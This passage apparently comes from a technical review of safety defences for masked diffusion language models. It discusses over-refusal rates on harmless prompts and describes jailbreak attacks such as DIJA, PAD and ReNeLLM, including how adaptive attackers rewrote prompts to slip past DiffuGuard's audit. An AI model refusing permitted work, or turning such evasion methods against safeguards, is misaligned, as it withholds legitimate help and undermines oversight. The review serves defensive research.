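Recovery Alignment also helped against PAIR and Crescendo, attacks that do not insert text into the response. Yamabe and Sakuma suggest that any harmful answer has to pass through partly harmful states, which gives the model more chances to detect the harm and recover. ReNeLLM still largely defeats Recovery Alignment, perhaps because its disguised scenarios make the harmful text look harmless too.

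The results on 50 AdvBench requests were similar. DIJA's success rate fell from 94% to 18% on LLaDA and from 94% to 26% on LLaDA 1.5, but it stayed above 50% on MMaDA.

Across 11 ability benchmarks, LLaDA's average rose slightly, from 52.2 to 52.6. But its score on HumanEval, the programming test, fell from 22.0 to 17.1, or about eight problems out of 164. Training from blank responses lowered that score only to 20.7, so recovery training may somewhat reduce programming ability.

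### What each method prepares the model for

The three methods differ most in what the model sees in the response during training:

| | MOSA | A2D | Recovery Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible response text | None | A random selection of tokens from a harmful answer | A random selection of tokens from a harmful answer |
| How much is visible | Nothing | Anything from none to nearly all | A few tokens at first, then more, up to a set maximum |
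| What training rewards | A prepared refusal between tokens 20 and 60 | The end-of-text token in every blank | Any completion that the reward model scores highly |
| What happens to harmful text already present | Not covered | It stays, and the model adds nothing | It stays, and the model writes a safe response around it |

None of the three papers compares all three methods. Yamabe and Sakuma compare Recovery Alignment with their version of MOSA, which did worse in every LLaDA test on JailbreakBench except plain requests, where both scored zero. Jeung and colleagues compare A2D only with more general training methods.

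The separate LLaDA results for A2D and Recovery Alignment on JailbreakBench are not a reliable comparison of the two methods. DIJA succeeded 1.3% of the time against A2D and 35.7% against Recovery Alignment, while ReNeLLM succeeded 15.0% of the time against A2D and 72.3% against Recovery Alignment. Yamabe and Sakuma allowed ReNeLLM up to 20 rounds, with up to 20 rewrites in each. They also counted a response as harmful if GPT-4o scored it at 3 or more out of 5. Llama Guard classified only 11.7% of responses as harmful for the same DIJA attack on the same model.

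The judges may also have scored different text. In A2D's missing-sentence test, nearly all of a harmful answer is present before the model starts writing. A judge that scored the whole text would probably have rated most cases harmful whatever the model did, so the near-zero rates suggest that the judge scored only what the model added. If the DIJA test worked the same way, an A2D model could pass by adding nothing. A Recovery Alignment model would have a harder task if its judge scored the attacker's words along with the model's.

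### Attackers who know the defence

Xie and colleagues adapted three attacks to target the middle of the response instead of the opening. The adapted attacks succeeded against the MOSA model about 4% to 5% of the time. A version of GCG aimed at the 30th token succeeded less than 4% of the time. In these tests, the attacker knew where the refusal would be but could only change the request.

Jeung and colleagues tested A2D by adding instructions to the ReNeLLM attack that asked for the longest possible answer or told the model not to use the end-of-text token. These instructions lowered the attack's success rate on LLaDA from 17.5% to 13.1% and 12.5%, respectively. This result is weak evidence about people who run an open model themselves, because they can control the sampler directly. *MaskForge* is the more serious test of A2D, and its attack mostly succeeded.

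Yamabe and Sakuma tested Recovery Alignment against attacks designed to exploit the priming vulnerability, but did not design an attack to get around the training itself. The test with about 32 tokens gives some idea of what such an attack could do, since adding more harmful text made half of LLaDA's responses harmful again.

### Harmless requests

MOSA has the least evidence on over-refusal. Its training used only harmful questions, and the main protection for the model's behavior on other requests was a penalty for drifting from the original model. Xie and colleagues tested the model on mathematics, knowledge and programming, but not on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

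Yamabe and Sakuma found that training only on harmful examples made their models refuse too much, so they added harmless examples. They do not report how often the final models refused harmless requests.

Jeung and colleagues report that the A2D models refused none of the safe prompts in XSTest. This is surprisingly good, since Hazimeh and colleagues found that LLaDA and Dream each refused more than a tenth of them without any defence. Either A2D made the models less cautious about these prompts, or the two studies counted refusals differently.

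The A2D models did less well on 70 long, harmless prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench. After training, LLaDA answered 33 of them, down from 39, and LLaDA 1.5 answered 38, up from 32. Dream, which was already refusing most of them, answered nine, down from ten. These differences are small enough to be chance, but they do not support the claim that A2D avoids false refusals on long prompts.

All these tests began with a blank response. None of the three papers measures false refusals in harmless infilling, such as completing the middle of a security program that mentions passwords and attacks. A2D could be especially disruptive in this setting because a mistaken refusal would leave an unexplained gap in the code.

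## LLaDA 1.5: preference training without exact likelihoods

MOSA, A2D and Recovery Alignment are specialized methods for teaching a diffusion model to refuse. Developers of autoregressive models often use a more general method, in which they collect two answers to the same request and train the model to prefer the better one. This is safety training when the better answer is a refusal. The usual version requires the exact probability of each answer, which a masked diffusion model cannot easily compute.

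### Direct preference optimization

In the older approach to preference training, developers fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to score well on it. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) lists the drawbacks: each update needs fresh answers from the current model, training is unstable, and the model can exploit flaws in the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

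Let $y_w$ be the preferred answer to a request $x$ and $y_l$ the rejected one. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before the training. For any answer $y$, the change in log-probability since the start of training is

$$h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

DPO computes a margin $s = \beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]$ and minimizes

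$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma(s)\right], \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

The margin measures how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one, scaled by $\beta$. Suppose $y_w$ is a refusal and $y_l$ a harmful answer. At the start, the two models are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training then raises the refusal's log-probability by 2.5 and lowers the harmful answer's by 2.5, a $\beta$ of 0.2 gives a margin of 1 and a loss of 0.31.

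Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* that developers widely use DPO for safety, but find that it overfits. *Suan* (2026) describes SafeDPO, a variant that also uses a safe or unsafe label for each answer. These methods suit autoregressive models, which can compute each of the margin's four log-probabilities in one pass.

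### Four estimates per pair

The exact probability of an answer under a masked diffusion model is a sum over all the ways of filling it in, which has too many terms to compute (*Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models*, 2026). *LLaDA 1.5* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces each log-probability in the DPO margin with its ELBO.

To estimate the ELBO of an answer with $L$ tokens, they pick a number $l$ from 1 to $L$ at random, mask $l$ randomly chosen tokens, and compute

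$$\frac{L}{l}\sum_{i \text{ masked}} \log p_\theta(y^i \mid x, \text{visible tokens}).$$

The average over all possible draws is the ELBO, but a single draw can be far from it. In a 100-token answer with one masked token, the estimate is 100 times that token's log-probability. The estimate is about −1 if the model gave the token a probability of 99%, and about −461 if the probability was 1%.

Nie and colleagues used 128 maskings for each ELBO. At that number, the four ELBOs for one preference pair would take 512 passes through the model, and Zhu and colleagues had 350,000 pairs.

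Besides this noise, the ELBO itself is lower than the true log-probability. Zhu and colleagues argue that the gap is negligible for a well-trained model and that the symmetry of the DPO loss reduces its effect. The gaps cancel exactly at the start of training, when the policy and the reference are the same model, but they may not stay equal once training changes the policy.

### Why noise raises the loss

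Noise distorts the loss even when the estimated margin is right on average. Suppose the true margin is 1, but the estimate is equally likely to be 3 or −1. The loss at the true margin is 0.31. The loss is 0.05 at 3 and 1.31 at −1, so the average is 0.68, almost the loss of a model that has learned nothing from the pair.

The cause is that $-\log\sigma(s)$ is convex. It falls steeply when the margin is negative and flattens out when the margin is positive, so underestimating the margin raises the loss more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

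Noise also changes the size of each pair's update, which is proportional to $\sigma(-s)$. This factor is 0.27 at the true margin but 0.05 or 0.73 at the two estimates, so the update would be either less than a fifth of the correct size or nearly three times the correct size.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the bias in the loss is at most the standard deviation of the estimated margin, averaged over pairs, and that a similar bound holds for the added variance. The bound is loose in the example, where the standard deviation is 2 and the bias is 0.37, but reducing the noise in the margin still limits both errors.

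### How LLaDA 1.5 spends its maskings

Zhu and colleagues' method, Variance-Reduced Preference Optimization (VRPO), uses eight maskings per ELBO by default, which takes about eight times as much computation as using one. Training took about 405 H100 hours, which they estimate is less than 0.5% of the computation used for pretraining.

Each of the eight maskings needs a masking level (how much of the answer to hide) and a choice of which tokens to hide. Let $V_t$ be the variance that comes from the level and $V_y$ the variance that comes from the choice of tokens. With $n_t$ levels and $n_y$ maskings at each, the variance of the estimate is

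$$\frac{V_t}{n_t} + \frac{V_y}{n_t n_y}.$$

With eight maskings in total, the second term is always $V_y/8$. The first term falls from $V_t$ when all eight use the same level to $V_t/8$ when each uses a different one, so VRPO draws a new level for every masking.

VRPO also uses the same maskings for the policy and the reference, because the margin depends on the difference between their ELBOs. For any two estimates $A$ and $B$,

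$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B) = \operatorname{Var}(A) + \operatorname{Var}(B) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(A,B).$$

If a shared masking hides the hardest words in an answer, both models get a low score, and subtracting one score from the other removes most of the effect. The two models are identical at the start of training, so shared maskings correctly give a difference of exactly zero, while separate maskings could make the models look very different. Zhu and colleagues call sharing the maskings antithetic sampling, although statisticians usually call it common random numbers.

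### Ablations and scores

Zhu and colleagues trained LLaDA with different settings to test each part of the method. Gradient variance here means the noise that the estimates add to the model's updates, measured in one layer. The last four columns are scores on school mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval), following precise instructions (IFEval) and open-ended requests (Arena-Hard).

| Maskings per ELBO | Masking levels | Shared with reference | Margin variance | Gradient variance | GSM8K | HumanEval | IFEval | Arena-Hard |
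|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes | 44.0 | 13.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 | 63.9 | 13.5 |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | 7.3 | 4.7 | 81.4 | 48.2 | 64.8 | 13.8 |
| 4 | 2 | Yes | 4.7 | 2.5 | 82.3 | 48.8 | 66.2 | 13.4 |
| 4 | 4 | Yes | 2.2 | 2.5 | 82.8 | 51.2 | 66.1 | 13.9 |
| 4 | 4 | No | 2183.7 | 10.6 | 82.0 | 47.0 | 65.8 | 15.6 |
| 8 | 8 | Yes | 1.0 | 1.6 | 83.3 | 52.4 | 66.2 | 14.3 |

Using separate maskings for the reference made the margin variance about a thousand times as large, but the gradient variance only about four times as large. The gradient variance grew less because the reference is frozen, so its ELBOs affect only the weight $\sigma(-s)$ that each pair receives, which always lies between 0 and 1. The direction of the update depends only on the policy. This may explain why the GSM8K score fell by less than a point. Zhu and colleagues suggest instead that separate maskings expose the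 model to more varied data, which could help on some tasks.

Increasing the number of maskings from one to eight reduced the margin variance by a factor of 44, but the formula predicts a factor of eight when both models are fixed. The measurements used 128 pairs and a checkpoint from training, so a few extreme pairs or a difference between checkpoints could explain the discrepancy.

Benchmark scores are only loosely related to the variance. The Arena-Hard score was highest in the setting with the noisiest margin. Three of the six settings left HumanEval below LLaDA's original 49.4, though a two-point difference on HumanEval is only about three problems.

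LLaDA 1.5 is the model trained with eight maskings. It scored higher than LLaDA on GSM8K (83.3 versus 78.6), graduate-level science questions (36.9 versus 33.3), IFEval (66.2 versus 62.2) and Arena-Hard (14.3 versus 10.0). Its score on a harder mathematics test was barely different (42.6 versus 42.2), and its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, was lower (35.7 versus 37.0).

It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from VRPO. With only one shared masking, the gain on GSM8K was already 1.5 of the 4.7 points. The data could also have helped, because Zhu and colleagues replaced some of the preferred answers with answers from stronger models. Fine-tuning LLaDA on the preferred answers alone would have separated the two effects, but they do not report doing this.

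### Reinforcement learning from a single pass

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and learns from their rewards. GRPO, the algorithm behind Recovery Alignment, gives each answer in a group an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average. Training then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. GRPO does this by comparing each answer's probability under the current model with its probability under a slightly older version, so it also needs likelihoods.

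In *d1*, Zhao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) adapted GRPO to LLaDA and called the result diffu-GRPO. They considered 128 passes per answer too slow, so they used a single pass with the whole answer masked. They then multiplied together the probabilities the model gave to each of the answer's tokens.

This ignores how the words depend on one another. In the earlier example about the sky, suppose the model always ends its answer with "red light" or "other colours", each half the time. With both positions masked, each of the four words has a probability of one half, so the estimate for "red light" is a quarter. The estimate is also a quarter for "red colours", which the model never writes when it fills in one word at a time. *Boundary-Guided Policy Optimization for Memory-efficient RL of Diffusion Large Language Models* (2025) calls this method's bias notable.

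Zhao, Gupta and colleagues also mask a few random words of the question, choosing different ones for each update. This let them update the model 12 or even 24 times on the same batch of answers, instead of the typical two, so they could generate fewer answers.

Despite the crude estimate, the training raised LLaDA's accuracy with 256-token answers from 76.7% to 79.8% on GSM8K, from 32.4% to 37.2% on competition mathematics, from 19.5% to 31.3% on the arithmetic game Countdown, and from 6.7% to 12.9% on small Sudoku puzzles. Fine-tuning on 1,000 worked solutions first raised all four scores a little further. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers trained a separate model for each task and reported its best checkpoint.

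### Pushing down a lower bound

The gap between the ELBO and the true log-probability matters more in reinforcement learning and DPO, because both have to make bad answers less likely. The ELBO is a lower bound, so raising it far enough forces the true log-probability up, but lowering it doesn't necessarily bring the true log-probability down.

Suppose a model can fill in a two-word answer from left to right or from right to left, and chooses the order at random. Each order initially produces the answer with probability 50%, but training reduces this to 0.01% for one order and leaves the other unchanged. The ELBO averages the logarithms of these two probabilities, which corresponds to a probability of 0.7%. The true probability is their ordinary average, about 25%. If the answer were harmful, someone relying on the ELBO would think training had almost eliminated it, but the model would still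 give it about a quarter of the time.

Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues (2025), in *SPG*, address this by using a different bound for bad answers. Their objective for a group of $g$ answers with advantages $A^j$ is

$$\frac{1}{g}\left[\sum_{A^j \ge 0} A^j\,\text{ELBO}(y^j) + \sum_{A^j < 0} A^j\,\text{EUBO}(y^j)\right],$$

where the EUBO is an upper bound on the log-probability. Because the log-probability lies between the two bounds, this objective never exceeds the one that would use exact values.

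The version they train with loses part of that guarantee. The upper bound takes the logarithm of an average, so an estimate from a few maskings tends to be too low, again by Jensen's inequality. The estimate is also unstable, so they blend it with the ELBO, and the blend may not be an upper bound.

Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues report gains of 3.6% on GSM8K, 18.4% on Countdown and 27.0% on Sudoku over the previous best reinforcement learning methods. They also changed how they mask the answers, so the upper bound is not the only difference from those methods. They pick one block of the answer, mask random tokens inside it, leave the earlier blocks visible and mask the later ones completely. This resembles LLaDA's input when it writes in blocks.

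### Cheaper estimates, and a way around them

Other researchers kept the ELBO and tried to estimate it better. *Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2025) presents GDPO, which replaces some random sampling with a deterministic scheme to reduce variance. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, Ou, Han and colleagues (2025) argue against assigning a separate probability to each token. Their method, ESPO, treats the whole answer as a single action with one ELBO and scores 20 to 40 points higher on Countdown than token-level methods.

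Noise remains a problem even when the answer is treated as a whole. GRPO compares the current and older models through a ratio of probabilities. This ratio is the exponential of a difference in log-probabilities, and the exponential is convex too. If the true ratio is 1 but the estimated difference is off by 1 in either direction with equal chance, the estimated ratio averages 1.54. *Boundary-Guided Policy Optimization for Memory-efficient RL of Diffusion Large Language Models* points out that the exponential also makes extra maskings take more memory, because the computer has to hold the calculations for all of them at once.

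By 2026, this kind of training was being used on larger models. *LLaDA2.1* (2026) reports speeding up the estimates by orders of magnitude, partly by processing all the blocks of an answer in one pass. *GDSD* (2026) notes that as few as four maskings can be enough, but that the bias of the ELBO can make training collapse.

*Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) belongs to a line of work that avoids the ELBO. When the model writes an answer, it follows a path, committing certain tokens at each step. The probability of that path can be computed, and training on it gives a policy gradient without the bias of a bound. The paper's main addition is to include the choice of positions in this probability, as well as the choice of tokens, which greatly improved performance. Path-based training takes a lot of computation because it has to process the intermediate states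 of every answer.

### DiffusionGemma's second training stage

After supervised fine-tuning, Google DeepMind trained DiffusionGemma with reinforcement learning and sampler distillation, which teaches a model to write in a few denoising steps what previously took many. The model first writes answers in many steps. Each update then rewards good answers and teaches the model to reach them in fewer steps.

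According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, this stage raised the average score on a science test and a coding test by 10 points and increased the number of tokens written per pass from five to nearly 20. It also made answers about half as long. Before this stage, the model often repeated the same token when limited to 48 steps.

Google DeepMind's description of the stage doesn't give a loss formula or a method of estimating likelihoods, so readers can't tell whether the problems with the ELBO apply. The training data came from an adapted version of the mix used for Gemma 4. The stated aims include helpfulness, mathematics, coding and following instructions, but not safety, and none of the reported benchmarks tests safety.

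### Which methods have been used for safety

Almost all the evidence for these methods comes from tasks other than refusing harmful requests:

| Method | How it estimates an answer's probability | Reported tests |
|---|---|---|
| VRPO (LLaDA 1.5) | ELBO, with maskings shared between policy and reference | Mathematics, science, code, general helpfulness |
| diffu-GRPO (d1) | One pass with the answer fully masked | Mathematics, puzzles, code |
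| SPG | ELBO for good answers, a blend of upper and lower bounds for bad ones | Mathematics, puzzles, code |
| GDPO | ELBO, with partly deterministic sampling | Mathematics, reasoning, code |
| ESPO | One ELBO for the whole answer | Mathematics, planning, code |
| DiffusionGemma's second stage | Not disclosed | Mathematics, knowledge, code, instructions, agent tasks |

LLaDA 1.5 is a partial exception, because its training data included some safety pairs. In Zhu and colleagues' breakdown, about 98% of the data covers creative writing, knowledge questions, mathematics and other listed categories, and the remaining pairs, roughly 7,000, cover safety and other tasks combined. Their "alignment" benchmarks measure helpfulness and instruction following, and none of them tests harmful requests.

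In Jeung and colleagues' tests, LLaDA 1.5 was only slightly safer than LLaDA on plain harmful requests and just as vulnerable to the infilling attack DIJA. General preference training with a few safety examples therefore seems to have improved safety little. These results are almost no evidence of what DPO would do with a large set of safety pairs.

Recovery Alignment uses reinforcement learning to train diffusion models for safety, as does MOSA in a looser sense. Ordinary GRPO would have difficulty matching Recovery Alignment because GRPO starts from blank responses, and a model that already refuses most requests seldom writes a harmful answer that training can penalize.

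DPO avoids this difficulty, since developers supply the rejected answers. On a masked model, it might also partly reduce the weakness that infilling attacks exploit. Training estimates the ELBO of a harmful answer by hiding some of its words and leaving the rest visible, then makes the hidden words less likely. It therefore includes partly harmful responses, which ordinary refusal training leaves out. However, the loss does not specify what should replace the hidden words, whereas A2D specifies an end-of-text token.

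The estimators built for reinforcement learning cover fewer of these cases. d1's estimator always masks the entire answer, so a safety reward would train the model only on blank responses, much as MOSA does. SPG's block-wise masking includes partly written answers, but never one with visible text in a later block, which is what an attacker creates by fixing the last line. Masking answers in the order the sampler fills them makes training more stable, but safety training would then miss the unusual states that attackers use.

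## DiffuGuard and the Safety-Aware Denoiser: defences that act during decoding

Developers can train a diffusion model to handle partly unsafe text. They can also leave the weights unchanged and alter the sampler so that the model writes such text less often or replaces it afterwards. Refusal-Aware Early Commitment does this with a list of refusal words. DiffuGuard, which Li and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, doesn't need a list. It adds random noise when choosing which tokens to keep, and it erases and rewrites the response when the prompt looks like a jailbreak.

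### How confident predictions crowd out refusals

Li and colleagues trace part of the problem to low-confidence remasking, the usual rule for choosing which tokens stay. They examined LLaDA's first three steps on jailbreak prompts. In one of the later layers, refusal words such as "sorry" and compliant words such as "Here" both had high probabilities, at different positions. The sampler keeps only a few predictions per step. If the compliant word is slightly more likely, it stays, the refusal word turns back into a mask, and every later prediction depends on the compliant word.

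To test this explanation, they made LLaDA keep randomly chosen predictions instead. On WildJailbreak, a set of harmful requests disguised with tactics that real users have tried, the attack success rate fell from 24.0% to 20.7%. Accuracy on GSM8K maths problems fell from 74.7% to 63.9%. The bias towards harmful text therefore seems real but small, and removing it through purely random selection makes the model much worse at mathematics.

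DiffuGuard's first part, Stochastic Annealing Remasking, uses most of the randomness at the start, when it should matter most. At step $n$ of $N$, the sampler ranks each position $i$ by

$$(1-\alpha_n)\,c_i + \alpha_n R_i, \qquad \alpha_n = \alpha_0\left(1 - \frac{n-1}{N-1}\right),$$

where $c_i$ is the model's confidence in its prediction and $R_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The starting weight $\alpha_0$ is 0.3 for LLaDA and 0.7 for Dream, and the weight falls to zero by the last step.

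Suppose the sampler can keep one of two predictions, a compliant word with confidence 0.9 or a refusal word with confidence 0.7. The usual rule always keeps the compliant word. With a noise weight of 0.3, the scores are $0.63 + 0.3R_1$ and $0.49 + 0.3R_2$, and the sampler keeps the refusal word about 14% of the time. Halfway through decoding, the weight is about 0.15. The gap between the scores before noise is then about 0.17, which is more than the noise can make up, so the sampler never keeps the refusal word.

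The noise affects only which predictions the model keeps, so it can't help unless a refusal word is already the top prediction somewhere. Wang and colleagues found that this was nearly always true at some point in LLaDA's unsafe answers.

Reducing the noise over time helps preserve accuracy. LLaDA scored 67.6% on GSM8K with a constant noise weight of 0.3, and 71.7% when the weight started at 0.3 and declined. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak was 21.0% in both cases.

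### Block-level Audit and Repair

The second part of DiffuGuard looks for prompts that distort the model's normal reaction to a request. It treats a jailbreak as a harmful core surrounded by a template, such as a fictional scenario or a partly written answer. The procedure has five steps:

1. The model processes the core alone, and the defence averages the resulting hidden states into one vector, $\mathbf{h}_{\text{core}}$.
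2. In the first denoising step on the full prompt, the defence computes the same kind of average, $\mathbf{h}_{\text{full}}$.
3. It measures how far apart the two vectors point:

$$\text{SD} = 1 - \frac{\mathbf{h}_{\text{core}} \cdot \mathbf{h}_{\text{full}}}{\lVert\mathbf{h}_{\text{core}}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{h}_{\text{full}}\rVert}.$$

4. If this safety divergence is at least 0.1, the sampler waits until the model has finished the first block, then turns a random 90% of the block's tokens back into masks.
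5. The model fills the gaps in eight extra steps. At each remasked position, the sampler forbids the token that was there before.

The divergence depends only on the prompt, so its value is fixed before the model writes anything, and the audit never uses the text of the block, despite its name. If someone makes a harmful request with no template, the core and the full prompt are identical, so the divergence is zero and the repair cannot start. The audit also requires the core as an input. In a benchmark the researchers have the original request, but a company would have to extract it from a user's prompt, and Li and colleagues give no method for doing so.

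The repair has to remask nearly all of the response to work. The infilling attack DIJA succeeded against LLaDA 63.3% of the time when the sampler remasked 75% of the tokens, and 26.5% of the time when it remasked 95%. For PAD, the other attack designed for diffusion models, the rates were 88.1% and 30.8%. In the main tests, LLaDA wrote its 128-token responses as a single block, so the repair rewrote most of a finished answer rather than catching a bad opening before the rest was written.

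### From 47.9% to 14.7%

Li and colleagues tested DiffuGuard on LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5, Dream and MMaDA with six sources of attacks: WildJailbreak, JailbreakBench, PAD, DIJA, AutoDAN (which evolves natural-sounding jailbreak prompts) and GCG. DiffuGuard alone reduced the average attack success rate from 47.9% to 27.8%. Adding a safety reminder to the prompt reduced it to 33.1% without DiffuGuard and to 14.7% with it. The table shows each model's average attack success rate over the six sources, in percent.

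| Model | No defence | Reminder | DiffuGuard | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 47.1 | 30.4 | 31.1 | 17.5 |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 46.7 | 28.2 | 32.0 | 13.4 |
| Dream | 34.9 | 34.0 | 7.6 | 9.4 |
| MMaDA | 62.7 | 39.7 | 40.4 | 18.3 |

For three of the four models, a few sentences of instructions worked slightly better than DiffuGuard. GCG contributes little to these averages because its prompts came from an autoregressive model and never succeeded against LLaDA, LLaDA 1.5 or Dream, even without a defence.

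Removing one part at a time shows what each contributes on LLaDA:

| Decoding | WildJailbreak | PAD | DIJA | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 24.0 | 93.7 | 98.7 | 74.7 |
| Noise only | 21.0 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 71.7 |
| Repair only | 24.0 | 63.1 | 51.9 | 74.5 |
| Both | 21.0 | 59.6 | 51.9 | 71.7 |

The noise produces the whole gain on WildJailbreak and causes nearly all the loss of accuracy in mathematics. Almost all the protection against PAD and DIJA comes from the repair, as the fixed text in these attacks stays in place no matter what order the model fills the gaps in.

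Li and colleagues call the added time negligible. With their settings, the audit takes one extra pass through the model and a repair takes eight more, so a 64-step response should need under 2% more passes without a repair and about 14% more with one.

They also report no significant effect on 500 harmless requests. However, a plain harmless request has no template, so the audit cannot raise a false alarm if it treats the whole request as the core. Harmless prompts with templates, such as half-completed forms or code, would be a harder test.

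### Repeat tests and informed attackers

Two groups with rival defences have repeated parts of this evaluation. In *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026) tested DIJA on requests from AdvBench, as Li and colleagues had. DiffuGuard reduced DIJA's success rate against LLaDA only from 83.1% to 74.6%. Against Dream, it reduced the rate from 84.6% to 6.0%, close to the original result, but on JailbreakBench the rate against Dream fell only from 84% to 81%.

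*Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) found that DiffuGuard raised Dream's average rate on JailbreakBench across three attacks from 18.5% to 42.2%. About nine in ten of the outputs were broken, meaning empty, repetitive or full of stray characters. Judges handle such text unpredictably. In an example from Yusuf and colleagues, Dream with DiffuGuard wrote an incoherent string, which the judge rated safe. Dream's very low rates could therefore partly reflect damaged text. In the original tests, Dream kept most of its accuracy in mathematics, so the damage may depend on settings such as block size, which Lee and colleagues set to 32 tokens.

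The reminder is also less dependable than one would expect from the 14.7%. Lee and colleagues found that the same wording raised LLaDA's average on JailbreakBench from 41.4% to 50.7%. Most of the increase came from an attack that puts a long role-playing instruction before the request.

Attackers who know about the audit can weaken it. Li and colleagues had another language model rewrite PAD prompts to lower the safety divergence. With DiffuGuard and the reminder in place, the rewriting raised PAD's success rate from 24.4% to 65.6% on LLaDA and from 37.3% to 84.6% on Dream. Li and colleagues describe the defence as robust, but on Dream the rewritten prompts worked almost as well as with no defence (98.3%).

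### Guidance: reweighting predictions with a classifier

DiffuGuard's noise changes which predictions stay, while guidance changes the predictions themselves. Let $z_t$ be the current unfinished text, $z_s$ a possible next version with less noise, and $y$ the property the developer wants, such as being safe. *Simple Guidance Mechanisms for Discrete Diffusion Models* gives the rule, in a paper from 2024, as

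$$p^\gamma(z_s \mid y, z_t) \propto p(y \mid z_s)^\gamma\, p_\theta(z_s \mid z_t).$$

The last factor is the diffusion model's prediction, and $p(y \mid z_s)$ is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the text has the property. With $\gamma = 1$, the formula is Bayes' rule. A larger $\gamma$ gives the classifier more influence.

Suppose the unfinished text is "You are □", and the model gives "stupid" a probability of 0.6 and "mistaken" 0.4. A classifier rates the first version 10% likely to be polite and the second 90%. Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.06 and 0.36, which become 14% and 86% after rescaling to add to one. With $\gamma = 2$, the products are 0.006 and 0.324, and "stupid" drops to about 2%.

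With two gaps, the exact rule needs a classifier score for every pair of words. A vocabulary of 100,000 words has ten billion pairs, so a practical sampler must approximate the rule. If it scores each gap separately, it may suppress "stupid" even when "not" would have filled the other gap.

This approach is attractive because a developer can add or replace the classifier without retraining the language model. Diffusion-LM, an influential early example from 2022, applied it to a continuous model. That model's noisy text consisted of vectors, so a classifier's gradient could be used to find the direction in which to move each vector. Tokens have no intermediate values, so masked and random-token models needed a different version, which researchers developed in 2024.

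*Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion* (2025) describes two of those methods. They need no classifier, and combine predictions made with and without the desired condition. One of them uses

$$p_{\text{guided}} \propto p_{\text{with}}^{\,w}\; p_{\text{without}}^{\,1-w}.$$

When $w$ is above 1, the second exponent is negative, so the rule favours words that the condition makes more likely.

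Safety often requires a negative condition, such as "not toxic". Researchers had already built operators for avoiding a condition, but for continuous diffusion. As late as November 2026, *Online Class Posteriors for Interpretable and Controllable Discrete Diffusion* described discrete diffusion as lacking both these operators and the class probabilities needed to weight them.

### Hard limits on toxicity

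Guidance makes unsafe words less likely, while constrained sampling tries to rule them out. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) guarantees that the output obeys any rule that a finite automaton can check. A finite automaton is a simple machine that reads text in order with a fixed amount of memory. A rule of this kind could ban certain phrases, but none can separate harmful answers from harmless ones.

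Cardei, Christopher and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Discrete Diffusion*, instead set a limit on a classifier's toxicity score. After a denoising step, the model has a set of predicted probabilities $x'$. The sampler looks for the closest set $y$ whose most likely text, $\hat{y}$, stays within the limit $\tau$:

$$\min_y\; D_{\text{KL}}(x' \,\Vert\, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(\hat{y}) \le \tau.$$

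Here $g$ is the toxicity score and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities. The sampler solves this iteratively by adding a penalty to the objective for exceeding the limit, adjusting the probabilities to lower the total, and raising the penalty if the text is still too toxic. Choosing the most likely word has no useful gradient, so the search uses a smooth approximation of that step.

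They tested the method on MDLM, a masked diffusion model with only 110 million parameters, using 1,000 toxic text openings. The constraint cut the share of continuations that exceeded a toxicity limit of 0.25 from 32.1% to zero. A plug-and-play method for GPT-2, an autoregressive model of similar size, reduced violations only from 33.2% to 16.1%. The constraint made MDLM's text less predictable to another language model (perplexity rose from 46.7 to 61.6), but a judge model rated it about as coherent as before.

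Zero violations is less impressive than it sounds, because a violation here means a high score from a surrogate classifier, and the sampler adjusts the text until such a classifier's score is low enough. In a separate experiment with molecules, Cardei and colleagues used one model to steer the sampler and an outside program to check the result. An outside check on toxicity would show whether the text had become less toxic or the classifier had just failed to detect its toxicity.

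### The identity behind the Safety-Aware Denoiser

The Safety-Aware Denoiser doesn't need a trained classifier. A developer gives it a collection of unsafe texts, and it pushes the model's predictions away from them. Yusuf and colleagues adapted the idea from image generation.

Imagine dividing all the training data into safe and unsafe texts. Let $r$ be the probability that the current half-masked text came from an unsafe one. An ideal model's prediction $D$ is then a weighted average of what it would predict from each group:

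$$D = r\,D_{\text{unsafe}} + (1-r)\,D_{\text{safe}}.$$

Solving for the safe prediction gives

$$D_{\text{safe}} = D + \beta\,(D - D_{\text{unsafe}}), \qquad \beta = \frac{r}{1-r}.$$

Suppose the model gives a word a probability of 30%, the word's probability based on the unsafe texts alone is 90%, and $r$ is 0.2. Then $\beta$ is 0.25, and the safe prediction is $0.30 + 0.25 \times (0.30 - 0.90) = 0.15$, or 15%. If the text so far looks harmless, $r$ is close to zero and the prediction hardly changes.

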